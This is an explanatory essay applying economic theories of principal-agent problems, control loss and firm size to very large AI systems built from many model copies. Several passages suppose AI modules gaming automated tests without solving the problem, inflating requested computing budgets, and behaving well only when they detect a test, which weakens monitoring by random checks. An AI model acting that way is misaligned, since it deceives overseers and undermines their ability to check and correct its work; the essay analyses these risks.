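# Principal-Agent Problems and the Limits of Firm Size as a Model for Very Large AI Systems

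## Why firms stop growing, and why the question is asked of AI

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, who has different aims and who knows or does things that the principal cannot fully see. Examples of principals and their agents are an owner and a hired manager, a patient and a surgeon, and a parliament and a government agency. Economists use the idea to explain how firms pay and supervise people, and as part of their answer to the older question of why firms stop growing. That question now applies to AI, because developers have begun to build systems out of hundreds or thousands of parts that work on their own for a while and pass results to one another. Nobody yet knows how large such a system can grow before it has the troubles of large companies, or whether it would have them at all.

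### Coase's question

Economists of the 1930s usually described the economy as coordinated by prices. If steel fetches more in shipbuilding than in bridges, it moves to the shipyards without anyone ordering it. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase pointed out that this description fails inside a company, where a worker changes departments because a superior tells him to. He asked why companies exist if prices can coordinate production.

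Coase replied that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out current prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Long-term contracts are also hard to write because the buyer cannot foresee exactly what the supplier should do next year. A firm replaces many contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow the employer's directions within certain limits, and the employer decides the details as they come up.

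If organising work inside a firm saves money, markets ought to disappear, so Coase also asked, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" He quoted the American economist Frank Knight, who argued that the chance of monopoly profit gives every firm a reason to keep expanding. Knight concluded that if competition survives, some equally powerful force must be making firms less efficient as they grow.

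Coase argued that a firm expands until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or having another firm organise it. Suppose a bakery spends £5 on searching and haggling for every delivery it buys from outside hauliers. Organising its own first delivery takes £2 of a manager's time, the second £3, the third £4 and the fourth £5. The bakery makes the first four deliveries with its own vans and hires hauliers for the rest.

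Coase's explanation of why firms stop growing depends on the cost of organising transactions inside the firm rising as it grows. He thought this would happen because each extra transaction takes more organising than the last, and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where people and materials would do the most good. He expected both effects to worsen as a firm's activities spread over a wider area, became less alike, or faced prices that changed more often. He also thought a large firm might have to pay more for staff, since some people would rather run a small business than a department of a big one.

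An organisation has economies of scale when its cost per unit falls as it grows, and diseconomies of scale when that cost rises. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) apply organisation theory to AI in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*. They trace economies of scale to specialisation, pooled resources and costs spread over more output. Diseconomies can come from resources that a firm cannot replicate, such as good managers, and from the growing number of communication pathways. They describe those pathways as multiplying exponentially, but they grow with the square of the number of people. If everyone may need to talk to everyone else, *n* people have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people have 45 and a thousand have 499,500. Hierarchies exist partly to avoid this growth in pathways.

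Coase's marginal rule is hard to dispute, so it explains little by itself. Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, wrote that the approach "had its origins in a tautology" and reported the complaint that a suitable choice of transaction costs can rationalise almost anything. A useful explanation has to specify which costs rise with size, and why.

### Principals, agents and agency costs

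One family of explanations starts from conflicts of interest. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) gave the definitions that most later writers use. In an agency relationship, one or more people (the principal) engage another (the agent) to perform a service on their behalf and give the agent some authority to make decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always act in the principal's. The resulting agency cost has three parts. In a restaurant with a hired manager, for example, the owner pays an accountant to check the till receipts (monitoring). The manager puts up a deposit or otherwise spends money to give assurances (bonding). And the manager still buys fish from a friend at a slightly high price, because the owner cannot check everything (residual loss).

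Jensen and Meckling studied only shareholders and top managers, but they stressed that the problem exists at every level. A chief executive cannot perfectly control the divisional vice presidents, who use some of the firm's resources for their own ends, and the vice presidents have the same problem with the people below them. This makes the agency problem a theory of firm size, because a taller hierarchy has more of these links, and Williamson had already modelled in 1967 how some of the leader's intent is lost at each one. Agency costs can arise even without a boss, and Jensen and Meckling noted that they incurred some themselves in writing a paper together.

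### A very large AI made of modules

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, and its owner can run many instances of it, called copies, at once. Copies start with the same dispositions but can behave quite differently after receiving different inputs. A module is a semi-autonomous part of a larger AI system, with its own inputs, working memory and sub-task. Modules may all be copies of one model, or they may run different models.

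A very large AI system might consist of one model running as several thousand copies. A coordinating instance is responsible for the overall task, such as writing a large database program. It splits the task into pieces and sends each piece to a copy, along with the instructions and files that piece seems to need. The copy works alone, perhaps for hours, and returns a result. The coordinating instance checks the results, fits them together and sends out the next round of work. Some copies run small teams of their own.

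Systems close to this already exist. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 AI agents (models that use tools and work through a task step by step) reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one that a computer can check line by line. The agents all ran an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the company Anthropic, and worked through a shared database. Two months earlier, Anthropic had published the first complete formalisation of the theorem, produced by dozens of AI agents. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a tree-shaped swarm at the software company Cursor that builds the database program SQLite from scratch.

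The most obvious practical reason developers split the work is limited context. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and irrelevant text crowds out what matters. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of one AI agent that reads a customer's entire order history and hands the main agent a summary of 50 to 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The guide recommends such a split when a sub-task turns up more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main job. This saves context, but the main agent then has no information about the order history beyond the summary.

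Parallel work is another reason. In Anthropic's research system, a lead AI agent breaks up a question and starts several other agents to search different aspects of it at the same time, so together they can search more than one agent could.

Signal delay would matter for a system spread over several sites. Light in optical fibre travels roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message between data centres 4,000 kilometres apart takes at least 20 milliseconds each way. A processor running at one billion cycles a second completes 20 million cycles in that time. The distant module must either wait for instructions or decide using what it already knows. The delay is negligible for a team of today's AI agents, which take seconds or minutes over each step. It would limit a system whose parts had to act together far more quickly, and improving the model would not remove it.

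Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, repeat Coase's question about firms word for word and suggest that the obstacles to growth seem "*intrinsic* to humans but not to AI". People communicate slowly and know more than they can put into words, whereas artificial agents can exchange information almost at once. Most people also dislike work, while a designer can in principle choose a reward function that gives an AI agent no incentive to shirk. If so, an organisation of AI agents could outgrow any company. However, the writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is sceptical that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability.

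### Different goals, or different information

Hadfield and Koh's argument combines two problems that are better treated separately. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011), a survey of the economics of organisations, separates them. People may fail to reach a common aim because they each pursue different aims. But even people who all want the same thing have to exchange information, coordinate and make joint decisions, and the talking, reading and thinking involved take time and energy.

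A goal-difference cost is a coordination cost that would vanish if every part wanted exactly the same thing. Suppose a householder pays a plumber by the hour and stays home from work to make sure the plumber does not dawdle. The lost morning is a goal-difference cost, because a plumber who cared as much about the householder's money would not need watching. An information cost remains even when every part wants the same thing. Suppose a couple both want milk in the fridge but cannot reach each other by phone, so each buys a bottle on the way home. No contract or bonus would have prevented the duplicate purchase, because their goals already matched. For a module, "wanting" is shorthand for whatever its training and instructions lead it to pursue.

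The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of the pure information case from the 1950s on. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may base them on different information. Member *i* sees only a signal *y*ᵢ that depends on the state of the world, *x*, and chooses an action *a*ᵢ based on that signal. Every member wants the same quantity, ω(*x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), to be as high as possible on average. Garicano and Prat point out that better information for any single member can never lower the team's expected result, because that member could always go on acting as before. This guarantee no longer holds when aims differ, since a better-informed agent may use the knowledge against the principal.

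A firm can fall short of its best production plan even when none of its members is selfish. Thomas Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, considers a firm with several divisions, each making one product. Each manager knows the week's costs in only one division, and the price of each product depends on how much all the divisions make. Even if the managers are loyal and selfless, or "well-programmed robots", as Marschak puts it, the best plan still depends on facts scattered among them. Sending every fact to one central place would be wasteful, because many would turn out not to matter, so the firm sends fewer messages and accepts a less than perfect plan. Marschak then treats members' self-interest as an additional problem.

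Differences in goals create costs only when information is also limited, but limited information can create costs even among agents with the same goal. Williamson's theory assumes that human agents have limited foresight and knowledge and are prone to opportunism, by which he means self-interest that extends to deceit. He held that the problems of contracting vanish if either assumption fails. A householder who could see everything, for example, could pay the plumber for exactly the work done. A developer who gave every module the same aim would therefore remove agency costs, as some writers expect of copies of a single model, but information costs would remain. Modules could still duplicate work, like the couple who end up with two bottles of milk because neither knew the other was buying one.

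### Using the firm as a model

A firm is a model for such an AI only to the extent that the facts behind each limit on a firm's size also hold for modules. Some of these facts clearly concern people. The wish to be one's own master may make talent more expensive for a large firm, but it has no obvious counterpart in a module. The same is true of alienation, which Canbäck (1997), in *Limits of Firm Size*, lists among Williamson's causes. Alienated employees in specialised jobs lose sight of the purpose of their work and stop caring about it. But losing sight of the purpose is also a problem of missing information, and a module that lacks information about what its sub-task is for may do the wrong thing even if it follows its instructions exactly.

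The scarcity of good managers also looks different for AI, because a developer can copy the coordinating instance in moments, while a firm cannot duplicate its best manager. The copies would have to keep each other informed, though, so part of the problem would move from finding managers to coordinating them. Canbäck's list also includes the distortion of messages as they pass between layers, which Williamson attributed to managers' limited capacity to take in information. A context window is the same kind of limit.

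Opportunism is the assumption most in dispute. Hadfield and Koh expect designers to be able to prevent shirking, but they also compare a reward function to an incomplete contract, because neither can spell out everything the principal wants. They write of present AI agents that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". An AI agent that pursues a slightly wrong target creates an agency cost even if it never shirks. Economic theory cannot settle whether thousands of copies would all pursue the same wrong target or drift towards different ones, because that depends on how training works.

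Arguments about AI tend to leave out the other half of Coase's rule, the cost of using markets. Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to enlarge firms by making it cheaper to organise at a distance, but he added in a footnote that most inventions change the cost of using markets too. If the telephone reduced that cost more than it reduced the cost of managing, firms would shrink. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to make markets substantially cheaper to use by researching products and checking prices for their users. So even if a very large AI were cheap to run from the centre, trade among many smaller systems might be cheaper still.

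## Theory: hidden effort, measured tasks and control lost down a hierarchy

Formal work on conflicts of interest usually starts with an agent whose actions the principal cannot see. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard, a term they took from insurance, where a driver with full cover has less reason to lock the car. Jensen and Meckling applied the idea to a founder who sells shares to outsiders. If the founder owns the whole company and spends £1,000 of its money on a grander office, the founder loses £1,000. After selling 40% of the shares, the founder loses only £600, because the new shareholders bear the rest. Some luxuries that were not worth £1,000 to the founder are worth £600, so the founder buys them and the company loses value. The argument applies equally to competitive industries and monopolies, so competition does not solve the problem.

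Most employees of a large firm own none of it, so they bear almost none of the cost of their own slacking. The firm has to give them some other reason to work.

### Paying for results that depend on luck

An employer who cannot see effort can still pay for results, but results depend partly on luck. A farmhand on a fixed wage gains nothing by working harder, while one paid a share of the harvest works harder but also loses income in a drought. A farmhand who dislikes risk will want higher average pay before accepting a share, so a stronger incentive costs the landowner more.

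Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a formula for the best compromise. The agent receives a fixed sum plus a rate *b* for each unit of measured results, and measured results are effort plus random noise. With a single task, the best rate is

*b* = *v* / (1 + ρ*c*σ²)

Here *v* is what one more unit of effort is worth to the principal, ρ is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the noise, and *c* is how steeply the agent's burden rises with effort. Suppose *v* is £1 and ρ*c*σ² equals 1. The landowner should pay 50p for each measured pound of harvest. If the weather becomes twice as variable, σ² quadruples and the best rate falls to 20p. If the farmhand does not mind risk, ρ is zero and the best rate is the full £1.

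In that last case, the landowner can charge a fixed rent and let the farmhand keep the whole crop. Nobody then needs to watch the farmhand, who bears every consequence of working or not working. Harris and Raviv (1979) proved that, in general, the principal gains nothing from monitoring an agent who is indifferent to risk. For agents who dislike risk, Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, showed that imperfect extra information improves the contract whenever it reveals something about the agent's action that the result alone does not. A rain gauge, for example, helps the landowner judge whether a poor harvest was due to dry weather or too little work.

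Holmstrom (2018) warned in his Nobel lecture that "effort" in these models should not be taken literally. It stands for any action that the principal wants and the agent has some reason to avoid. The models can therefore apply to a module even though it does not get tired or want time off. For example, a developer who trains a model to give short answers, in order to save computing time, may produce a module that stops checking its work too early, as if it disliked effort.

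A module has no income to insure, so nothing obvious corresponds to the risk aversion ρ, and the trade-off between incentive and insurance largely disappears. A developer can tie a module's training reward entirely to results without compensating it for bearing risk. Noise in the reward still slows learning, because it obscures which of the module's actions helped. When many modules contribute to one result, the developer also has to work out what each of them added.

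### Strong rewards on the part that can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom were mainly interested in agents with more than one task. Their example was paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Such pay may make teachers work harder on basic skills, but tests measure curiosity and creative thinking poorly, and teachers have limited time. The stronger the rewards for test scores, the more pay teachers give up for each hour they spend on anything else. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave ninth-grade pupils answers to questions on the statewide test.

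In their starkest result, a homeowner hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure care, courtesy or good advice, and a job done with no care is worthless. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and does not mind how those hours are divided. On a fixed fee, the homeowner can ask for a sensible mixture of speed and care and get it. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, leads the builder to put every hour into speed. A penalty for speed would move every hour into care. The best contract therefore contains no incentives, even for a builder who is indifferent to risk.

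The same reasoning helps explain why companies give their employees weaker incentives than independent businesses face. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid the chain at most 10% of sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically received no explicit bonus on sales or profit. The franchisee also owned the restaurant's long-term value, so had a reason to look after it. A manager who earned a 90% commission but did not own that value would have had a strong reason to let the restaurant deteriorate. These facts fit the theory but don't test it, because chains may choose which restaurants to franchise for other reasons. If the theory is right, a firm that buys independent businesses has to weaken their incentives, which partly answers Williamson's later puzzle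 about why large firms cannot simply copy small ones.

This model carries over to modules more directly than any other in the literature. It requires an agent with limited attention and a measure that covers only part of what the principal wants, but the agent need not be averse to risk or dislike all work. A module has a limited context window and computation budget, and developers train models on what they can score. Suppose a developer rewards a coding module for passing automated tests, which is easy to measure, unlike how well a later programmer can understand the code. The harder the developer trains on test results, the more the module may neglect clarity or find ways to satisfy the tests without solving the problem.

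An employer can drop a badly designed bonus, and the employee's behaviour will probably change with it. A training reward, however, shapes a module's tendencies before the module starts its task, and the coordinating instance cannot remove them by changing the terms.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies are also available to a developer. One is to separate the jobs, so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure, under strong incentives, and another does the rest. Firms can do this only as far as their staff's skills and hours allow, whereas a developer can start a separate module for each task. Another remedy is to restrict what else the agent may do. A salesperson on commission can be allowed to run errands during the day, because the commission gives them a reason to return to work, but an office worker on a fixed salary needs stricter rules. By the same logic, a module whose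 work is hard to check should have access to fewer tools. Where principal and agent share the same objective, the homeowner's problem does not arise and no reward is needed.

### Williamson's model of control loss

None of this explains why a firm's costs should rise with its size. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, proposed that they rise because each extra level of management loses some of what the level above intended. He drew on experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings along a chain, each person reproducing the previous version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. After eighteen people had redrawn a picture of an owl, it was recognisably a cat. Williamson thought orders going down a company and reports coming up would be distorted in the same way.

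In his model the owner sits at level 1 and directs *s* managers, each of whom directs *s* people, and so on down to level *n*, where the firm has *s*ⁿ⁻¹ production workers. A fraction α of the superior's intentions survives each step down, so control loss is 1 − α per level. Only αⁿ⁻¹ of the owner's intent reaches the production workers, so output is (α*s*)ⁿ⁻¹ instead of *s*ⁿ⁻¹.

Each unit of output sells for *P* and uses materials costing *r*. A production worker earns *w*, and people at each level earn β times as much as those directly below. As long as β is well below *s*, the whole wage bill comes very close to *ws*ⁿ/(*s* − β). The firm's net revenue is then

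(*P* − *r*)(α*s*)ⁿ⁻¹ − *ws*ⁿ/(*s* − β)

Adding a level multiplies the wage bill by *s* but multiplies output only by α*s*. However profitable the firm is when small, wages must eventually overtake revenue if α is below 1. To find the best size, treat *n* as if it could take any value and look for the point where one more sliver of a level adds as much to revenue as to wages. Differentiating and rearranging gives

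αⁿ⁻¹ = [*w*/(*P* − *r*)] × [*s*/(*s* − β)] × [ln *s* / ln(α*s*)]

and taking logarithms of both sides gives the best number of levels:

*n* = 1 + (1/ln α) × [ln(*w*/(*P* − *r*)) + ln(*s*/(*s* − β)) + ln(ln *s* / ln(α*s*))]

Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, prints the same formula, with the cost of materials already subtracted from the price.

Suppose each manager directs five people (*s* = 5), pay rises by half at each level (β = 1.5), and a worker whose effort entirely served the owner's purpose would bring in three times their wage (*w*/(*P* − *r*) = 1/3). The results depend heavily on α.

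| Share of intent surviving each level (α) | Best *n* from the formula | Best whole number of levels | Production workers | Share of the owner's intent reaching them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7.4 | 7 | 15,625 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 14.8 | 15 | about 6 billion | 49% |
| 0.99 | 74.2 | 74 | about 10⁵¹ | 48% |

With α at 0.90, the seven-level firm makes a profit of about 2,600 times a production worker's wage. An eighth level would give it five times as many workers but cut its profit to about 500 times that wage, and a ninth would put it into loss. In every row, the firm keeps growing until roughly half of what the owner wanted no longer gets done.

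The lower rows are unrealistic as descriptions of companies, since six billion is more than the world's entire workforce. Williamson held the price fixed however much the firm sold, but a real firm would flood its market long before reaching that size. The rows still show how sensitive the limit on size is to control loss. Cutting control loss from 10% to 5% per level doubles the best number of levels, and every added level multiplies the workforce by five. If a developer could get control loss between modules down to 1%, Williamson's model would give no practical reason to stop adding modules.

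The other assumptions matter less. A firm pays its managers more than its workers, whereas the coordinating instances in an AI system may be copies of the same model as the modules below them and cost the same to run. Setting β to 1 to remove this difference raises the best number of levels at α = 0.90 only from 7.4 to 8.7. The span *s* matters more than β, because α may depend on it. Williamson extended the model by assuming that managers with more subordinates control each one less well, with α = e^(−*ks*²). If five subordinates give an α of 0.90, ten give 0.66, and the best number of levels falls from 7.4 to 2.7. A coordinating instance with a limited context window likewise has less room for each module as the number of modules grows.

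### Two kinds of loss in one number

Williamson's model requires only that α, the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies, be below 1. The subordinate need not dislike effort, bear risk or want anything in particular, and may fall short through either unwillingness or misunderstanding. Williamson wrote that control loss will exist "even if the objectives are perfectly consonant" and will be worse when they are not.

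α combines the loss from differing goals with the loss from misunderstanding. If 95% of an instruction survives misunderstanding at each level, and 95% of what survives is carried out willingly, α is about 0.90. If the modules' goals exactly matched those of the coordinating instance, α would rise to 0.95. In the worked example, that takes the firm from seven levels to fifteen, a huge increase in size, but α is still below 1 and the limit remains. The even split between the two causes is an assumption, and nobody has measured the actual split for modules. If misunderstanding accounted for most of the loss, aligning the modules' goals would raise α much less.

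Some of the misunderstanding should be easier to avoid in software. Bartlett's subjects worked from memory, and a worker who receives a garbled order normally can't check the chief executive's original. A developer can store the original brief where every module can read it, so that none has to rely on a paraphrase, though a module can still misread the original. Storing the brief helps with orders going down more than with reports coming up. Williamson pointed out that a top executive who is already fully occupied must give up some detail about the old divisions to take on a new one. Similarly, a coordinating instance that receives reports from a hundred modules has to read shorter reports than one that receives ten, however accurately each report is written.

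van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, tried to isolate the effect of misunderstanding over time. They simulated one boss and one entirely honest, obedient worker. The boss gives orders based on what she knows, asks the worker for information, and uses the answers to frame her next orders and questions, with a little random distortion at each step. In eight of ten runs of 100 rounds, control collapsed suddenly and never recovered. It collapsed in the other two as well when they let the simulation run longer.

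The paper's title overstates this result. In an earlier version of the model, the quality of the worker's answers was proportional to the quality of the boss's questions, and control varied without collapsing. Control collapsed in a later version, which assumed that poor questions produce disproportionately poor answers. The justification for this assumption was a finding that people distort material more when it makes less sense to them. Which version a system of modules resembles would depend on whether a module asks for clarification or guesses when it receives a confused request.

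### Supervisors who need supervising

Williamson took α as given. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, tried to derive it from the behaviour of employees and supervisors who would both rather avoid doing their jobs. In their model, as Mookherjee describes it, a supervisor divides time equally among subordinates. An employee found to be working for only part of the week is paid only for that part, and one who is not observed is paid in full.

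An owner who supervises everyone personally soon reaches a limit, because each extra worker reduces the chance of catching any of the others slacking. Hiring supervisors relieves the owner, but then someone has to watch the supervisors. Calvo and Wellisz showed that slackness need not build up level by level, contrary to Williamson's assumption. The height of the hierarchy puts no limit on the firm's size if employees cannot tell when they are being watched, though it may if they can.

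A simple example of surprise checks shows why. Suppose that idling is worth £10 a day to an employee, that each supervisor checks one of three subordinates at random every day, and that an employee caught idling goes unpaid. A wage of £30 is just enough to keep everyone working, because a one-in-three chance of losing £30 is an expected loss of £10, which equals the gain from idling. The same wage keeps the supervisors working, so effort does not decline from one level to the next. If a worker produces £60 a day, three workers leave £90 after their wages. Three supervisors with nine workers leave £180 after everyone's wages, and each further level leaves more.

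Now suppose employees can see the supervisor coming and work only while watched. The owner spends a third of the day watching each of three supervisors, so each supervises for a third of a day. Each supervisor divides that time equally among three workers, who therefore each work for a ninth of a day. Together, the nine workers do one day's work. Adding a level gives 27 workers who each work for a twenty-seventh of a day, which is still one day's work in total, but with more people to pay.

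Later theorists disagree about how far the surprise-check result reaches. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject it and believe that Camacho and White's *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size* (1981) refuted it mathematically. Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, report that Yingyi Qian reached a conclusion similar to the surprise-check result in 1994, using a different model in which profit keeps rising with size. In Goubko and Mishin's own model, firm size has a limit for some plausible parameter values but not for others. Mookherjee concludes that economists have not fully succeeded in deriving Williamson's α from incentives. The safest reading is that hidden effort can limit a firm's size but does not have to.

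The assumption that matters for modules is that an agent behaves differently when it believes nobody is looking. A module with no aim of its own left over from training has no reason to do so, and monitoring it would only catch mistakes. A module with such an aim could be in either of Calvo and Wellisz's situations. A developer who records every step and later inspects a random sample is in effect making surprise checks, and can do so far more easily than a factory owner could. But a model that can tell a test from real use is like an employee who sees the supervisor coming, so its good conduct during tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

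### Paying for what subordinates know

Employees also know things that their superiors do not, and they can profit from this without shirking. McAfee and McMillan (1995), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, modeled a firm whose members each know part of what it can do. A subordinate who knows that a job is easy can claim it is hard and keep the difference, which economists call an information rent. The cost of these rents grows with the number of levels between the person who knows and the person who decides.

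For example, a workshop can do a job that is worth £130 to the owner. The job costs the workshop either £80 or £100 with equal probability, and only the workshop knows which. If the owner offers £100, the workshop always accepts and the owner earns £30. If the owner offers £80, the workshop accepts half the time and the owner earns £25 on average. The owner therefore offers £100 and every job gets done, but when the job costs £80, the workshop keeps £20 as an information rent.

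Now suppose the owner pays a division head, who then makes an offer to the workshop. The head knows no more than the owner about the workshop's costs and wants to keep as much of the price as possible. If the owner pays £110, the head can offer the workshop £100 and keep £10 for certain, or offer £80 and have an even chance of keeping £30, which is worth £15 on average. The head therefore offers £80. The head has reason to offer £100, which gets every job done, only if the owner pays at least £120. That would leave the owner £10, so the owner does better to pay £80 and let half the jobs go undone. With a second division head in the chain, the price needed to get every job done would rise to £160, more than the job is worth.

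Everyone in this example behaves sensibly, and nobody idles or misunderstands. In the earlier working-paper version, McAfee and McMillan (1990) describe how, in general, the owner recovers part of the rent by paying subordinates less than the full value of what they add, and the firm produces inefficiently as a result. They also conclude that because "hierarchies need rents in order to function", a firm with many levels may be unable to survive in an industry where competition has squeezed the rents out.

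Modules hold private information, because the coordinating instance sees only a summary of their work. But private information produces a rent only if its holder can gain from it. If training rewards a module for finishing within its computing budget, the module gains by asking for a larger budget than it needs, just as the workshop gains by claiming that every job costs £100. The rent would then take the form of wasted computation, and it would grow if the request passed through several levels that each added a margin. A developer can reduce the module's advantage by giving the same sub-task to a second copy and comparing how much computation each used. This requires a second run, and it reveals little if both copies learned to ask for too much.

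## Theory: why a large firm cannot simply leave its divisions alone

Williamson came to think that his control-loss model had not answered Coase's question. In the model, every decision goes through the top of the firm, and something is lost at each level as reports go up and orders come down. But an owner could buy a business, tell its managers to carry on exactly as before, and step in only when doing so would bring a net gain. Decisions left to those managers would avoid the losses in the model because they would not have to go through the top.

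Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, called the policy of leaving divisions alone except where stepping in would help selective intervention. Suppose two rival bakeries merge. If the new owner leaves them alone, they should do as well as before, and they can nearly always do something slightly better together, such as managing their cash, so the merged firm should come out ahead. The same reasoning applies to each further merger, until one firm owns everything. Since no firm does, something must go wrong with selective intervention.

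In *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asked why a dozen separate companies should ever do better than the same companies run as divisions of one firm. In his example, each separate company has its own chief executive, board and investors. The combined firm collects the same accounts for each division, pays each division head by the same formula, and issues tracking stocks, which are shares whose value follows a single division. Its chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating the divisions and otherwise does nothing. Hanson sorted the possible answers into "can't" (a division cannot reproduce the conditions of a separate firm) and "won't" (it could, but chief executives choose not to let it).

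### Why managers do not believe the promise

Williamson argued that a large firm cannot simply leave its divisions alone. He imagined a company buying a supplier from the owner who ran it. The former owner stays on as manager, sells parts to the buyer at a price set by an agreed formula, and keeps whatever profit the division makes. Economists call such rewards high-powered incentives, because the person who produces a gain keeps most of it. In return, the manager must follow the buyer's instructions when circumstances change, or leave.

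This arrangement gives the manager a reason to neglect the machines, which now belong to somebody else. Running them hard and skipping maintenance raises this year's profit and leaves the repair bill to a successor. The buyer can send inspectors, which it did not need to do when the supplier was independent.

The buyer can also cheat, because it now controls the internal price and decides how much of the firm's overheads to charge to the division. It can reduce the manager's profit without openly breaking any promise. An independent supplier who disliked the price could take the machines and sell to someone else, but a division manager cannot. Guaranteeing the manager's job does not help if the buyer can shrink the profit that comes with it. Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, describes a similar argument by Michael Riordan, that an owner who controls a division's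 accounts would sooner distort the record of its performance than pay out a very large reward. Merging gives the owner better information about the division, but it makes the owner's promises about rewards less believable.

The damage can occur even if the owner does not cheat, because managers who cannot check the accounts will suspect manipulation and will work and invest accordingly. Williamson thought the effect was strongest for innovation. An independent supplier that invents something can ignore a customer who asks for a fair share of the proceeds, but when a division invents something, other divisions can make the same request to a head office that has the power to grant it and dislikes large gaps in pay.

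One of his cases is the American conglomerate Tenneco, which had nearly 100,000 employees when it bought Houston Oil and Minerals, a company of 1,200 with a reputation for aggressive exploration, in late 1980. Tenneco agreed to keep Houston independent and offered its explorers special pay, but its administrators then insisted on applying the same pay standards to everyone. By October 1981 Houston had lost 34% of its managers and 25% of its exploration staff, many of them to smaller producers that offered a share of any oil they found. Another case, from the economist Branko Horvat, is a loss-making computer centre in a socialist enterprise. The enterprise's council promised the centre's staff a share of any improvement in its results. A capable new manager improved them enormously, but the council cancelled the scheme because it could not accept that the centre's staff should earn more than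 others. The centre went back to making losses.

Williamson rightly called his examples "merely suggestive". They show that owners sometimes break such promises, but not how often, or whether this is what usually stops firms from growing. His argument is also weaker for the many mergers in which salaried managers already ran both firms, because there is no owner-manager whose incentives the merger could spoil. He suggested that promotion in the merged firm would favour conciliators over people who argue hard for their unit, but he admitted that this cost was more speculative and probably weaker. He also described bureaucratic costs, such as head offices forgiving failures that a customer would punish and divisions trading favours. He expected the main limits on such mergers to be bureaucratic, though he noted that research on the subject was underdeveloped.

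Customers may also doubt a firm's promise to leave a division alone. Klein (2006), in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*, noted that the brewer Molson Coors tried hard to hide that it made Blue Moon, a "craft" beer. He took this as a sign that drinkers do not expect a corporate parent to leave a small brewery alone.

### What the doubt costs

A small calculation shows how much depends on the promise. Suppose the manager of a workshop can raise its yearly takings by *x* million pounds through better equipment and longer hours, at a personal cost of *x*²/2 million pounds, so that each further improvement costs more than the last. A manager who owns the workshop keeps all the takings, and so chooses *x* to maximise *x* − *x*²/2. The best choice is *x* = 1, where one more pound of takings costs exactly one pound. The workshop then takes an extra £1 million at a cost of £500,000, leaving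 a surplus of £500,000.

Now a large firm buys the workshop, and the manager expects it to take half of the extra takings in some way. The manager therefore maximises *x*/2 − *x*²/2 and chooses *x* = 0.5. Extra takings are £500,000 and the cost is £125,000, so the surplus is £375,000, which is £125,000 less than before the merger. The merger pays only if coordinating the workshop with the rest of the firm gains more than that. The loss comes from improvements the manager no longer makes, since the money the firm takes only changes hands.

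Both sides would gain if the firm could credibly promise to take a fixed £300,000 and no more. A manager who believed this would choose *x* = 1 and end up with £200,000 instead of £125,000, and the firm would get £300,000 instead of £250,000. But once the workshop has earned its extra £1 million, the firm would do better to take half of it, leaving the manager with nothing after costs. A manager who expects this chooses *x* = 0.5 from the start.

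More generally, a manager who expects to keep a share *s* of the takings chooses *x* = *s*, and the loss is (1 − *s*)²/2.

| Share the manager expects to keep | Extra takings | Surplus | Loss caused by the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £1,000,000 | £500,000 | none |
| 90% | £900,000 | £495,000 | £5,000 |
| 75% | £750,000 | £468,750 | £31,250 |
| 50% | £500,000 | £375,000 | £125,000 |
| 25% | £250,000 | £218,750 | £281,250 |

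If a manager expects to lose a tenth of the takings, the firm's surplus falls by only 1%. The prospect of losing takings limits firm size only where managers expect to lose a lot or where coordination brings little benefit. The 1% figure depends on the cost formula, but a small expected loss does little harm whenever costs rise smoothly, as they do here.

### Ownership as bargaining power

The example assumed that the firm takes half. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, explain why a new owner gets more of the return even when nobody cheats. No contract can cover everything, so someone must decide whatever it leaves open. Grossman and Hart define ownership as the right to make those decisions, which they call the residual right of control.

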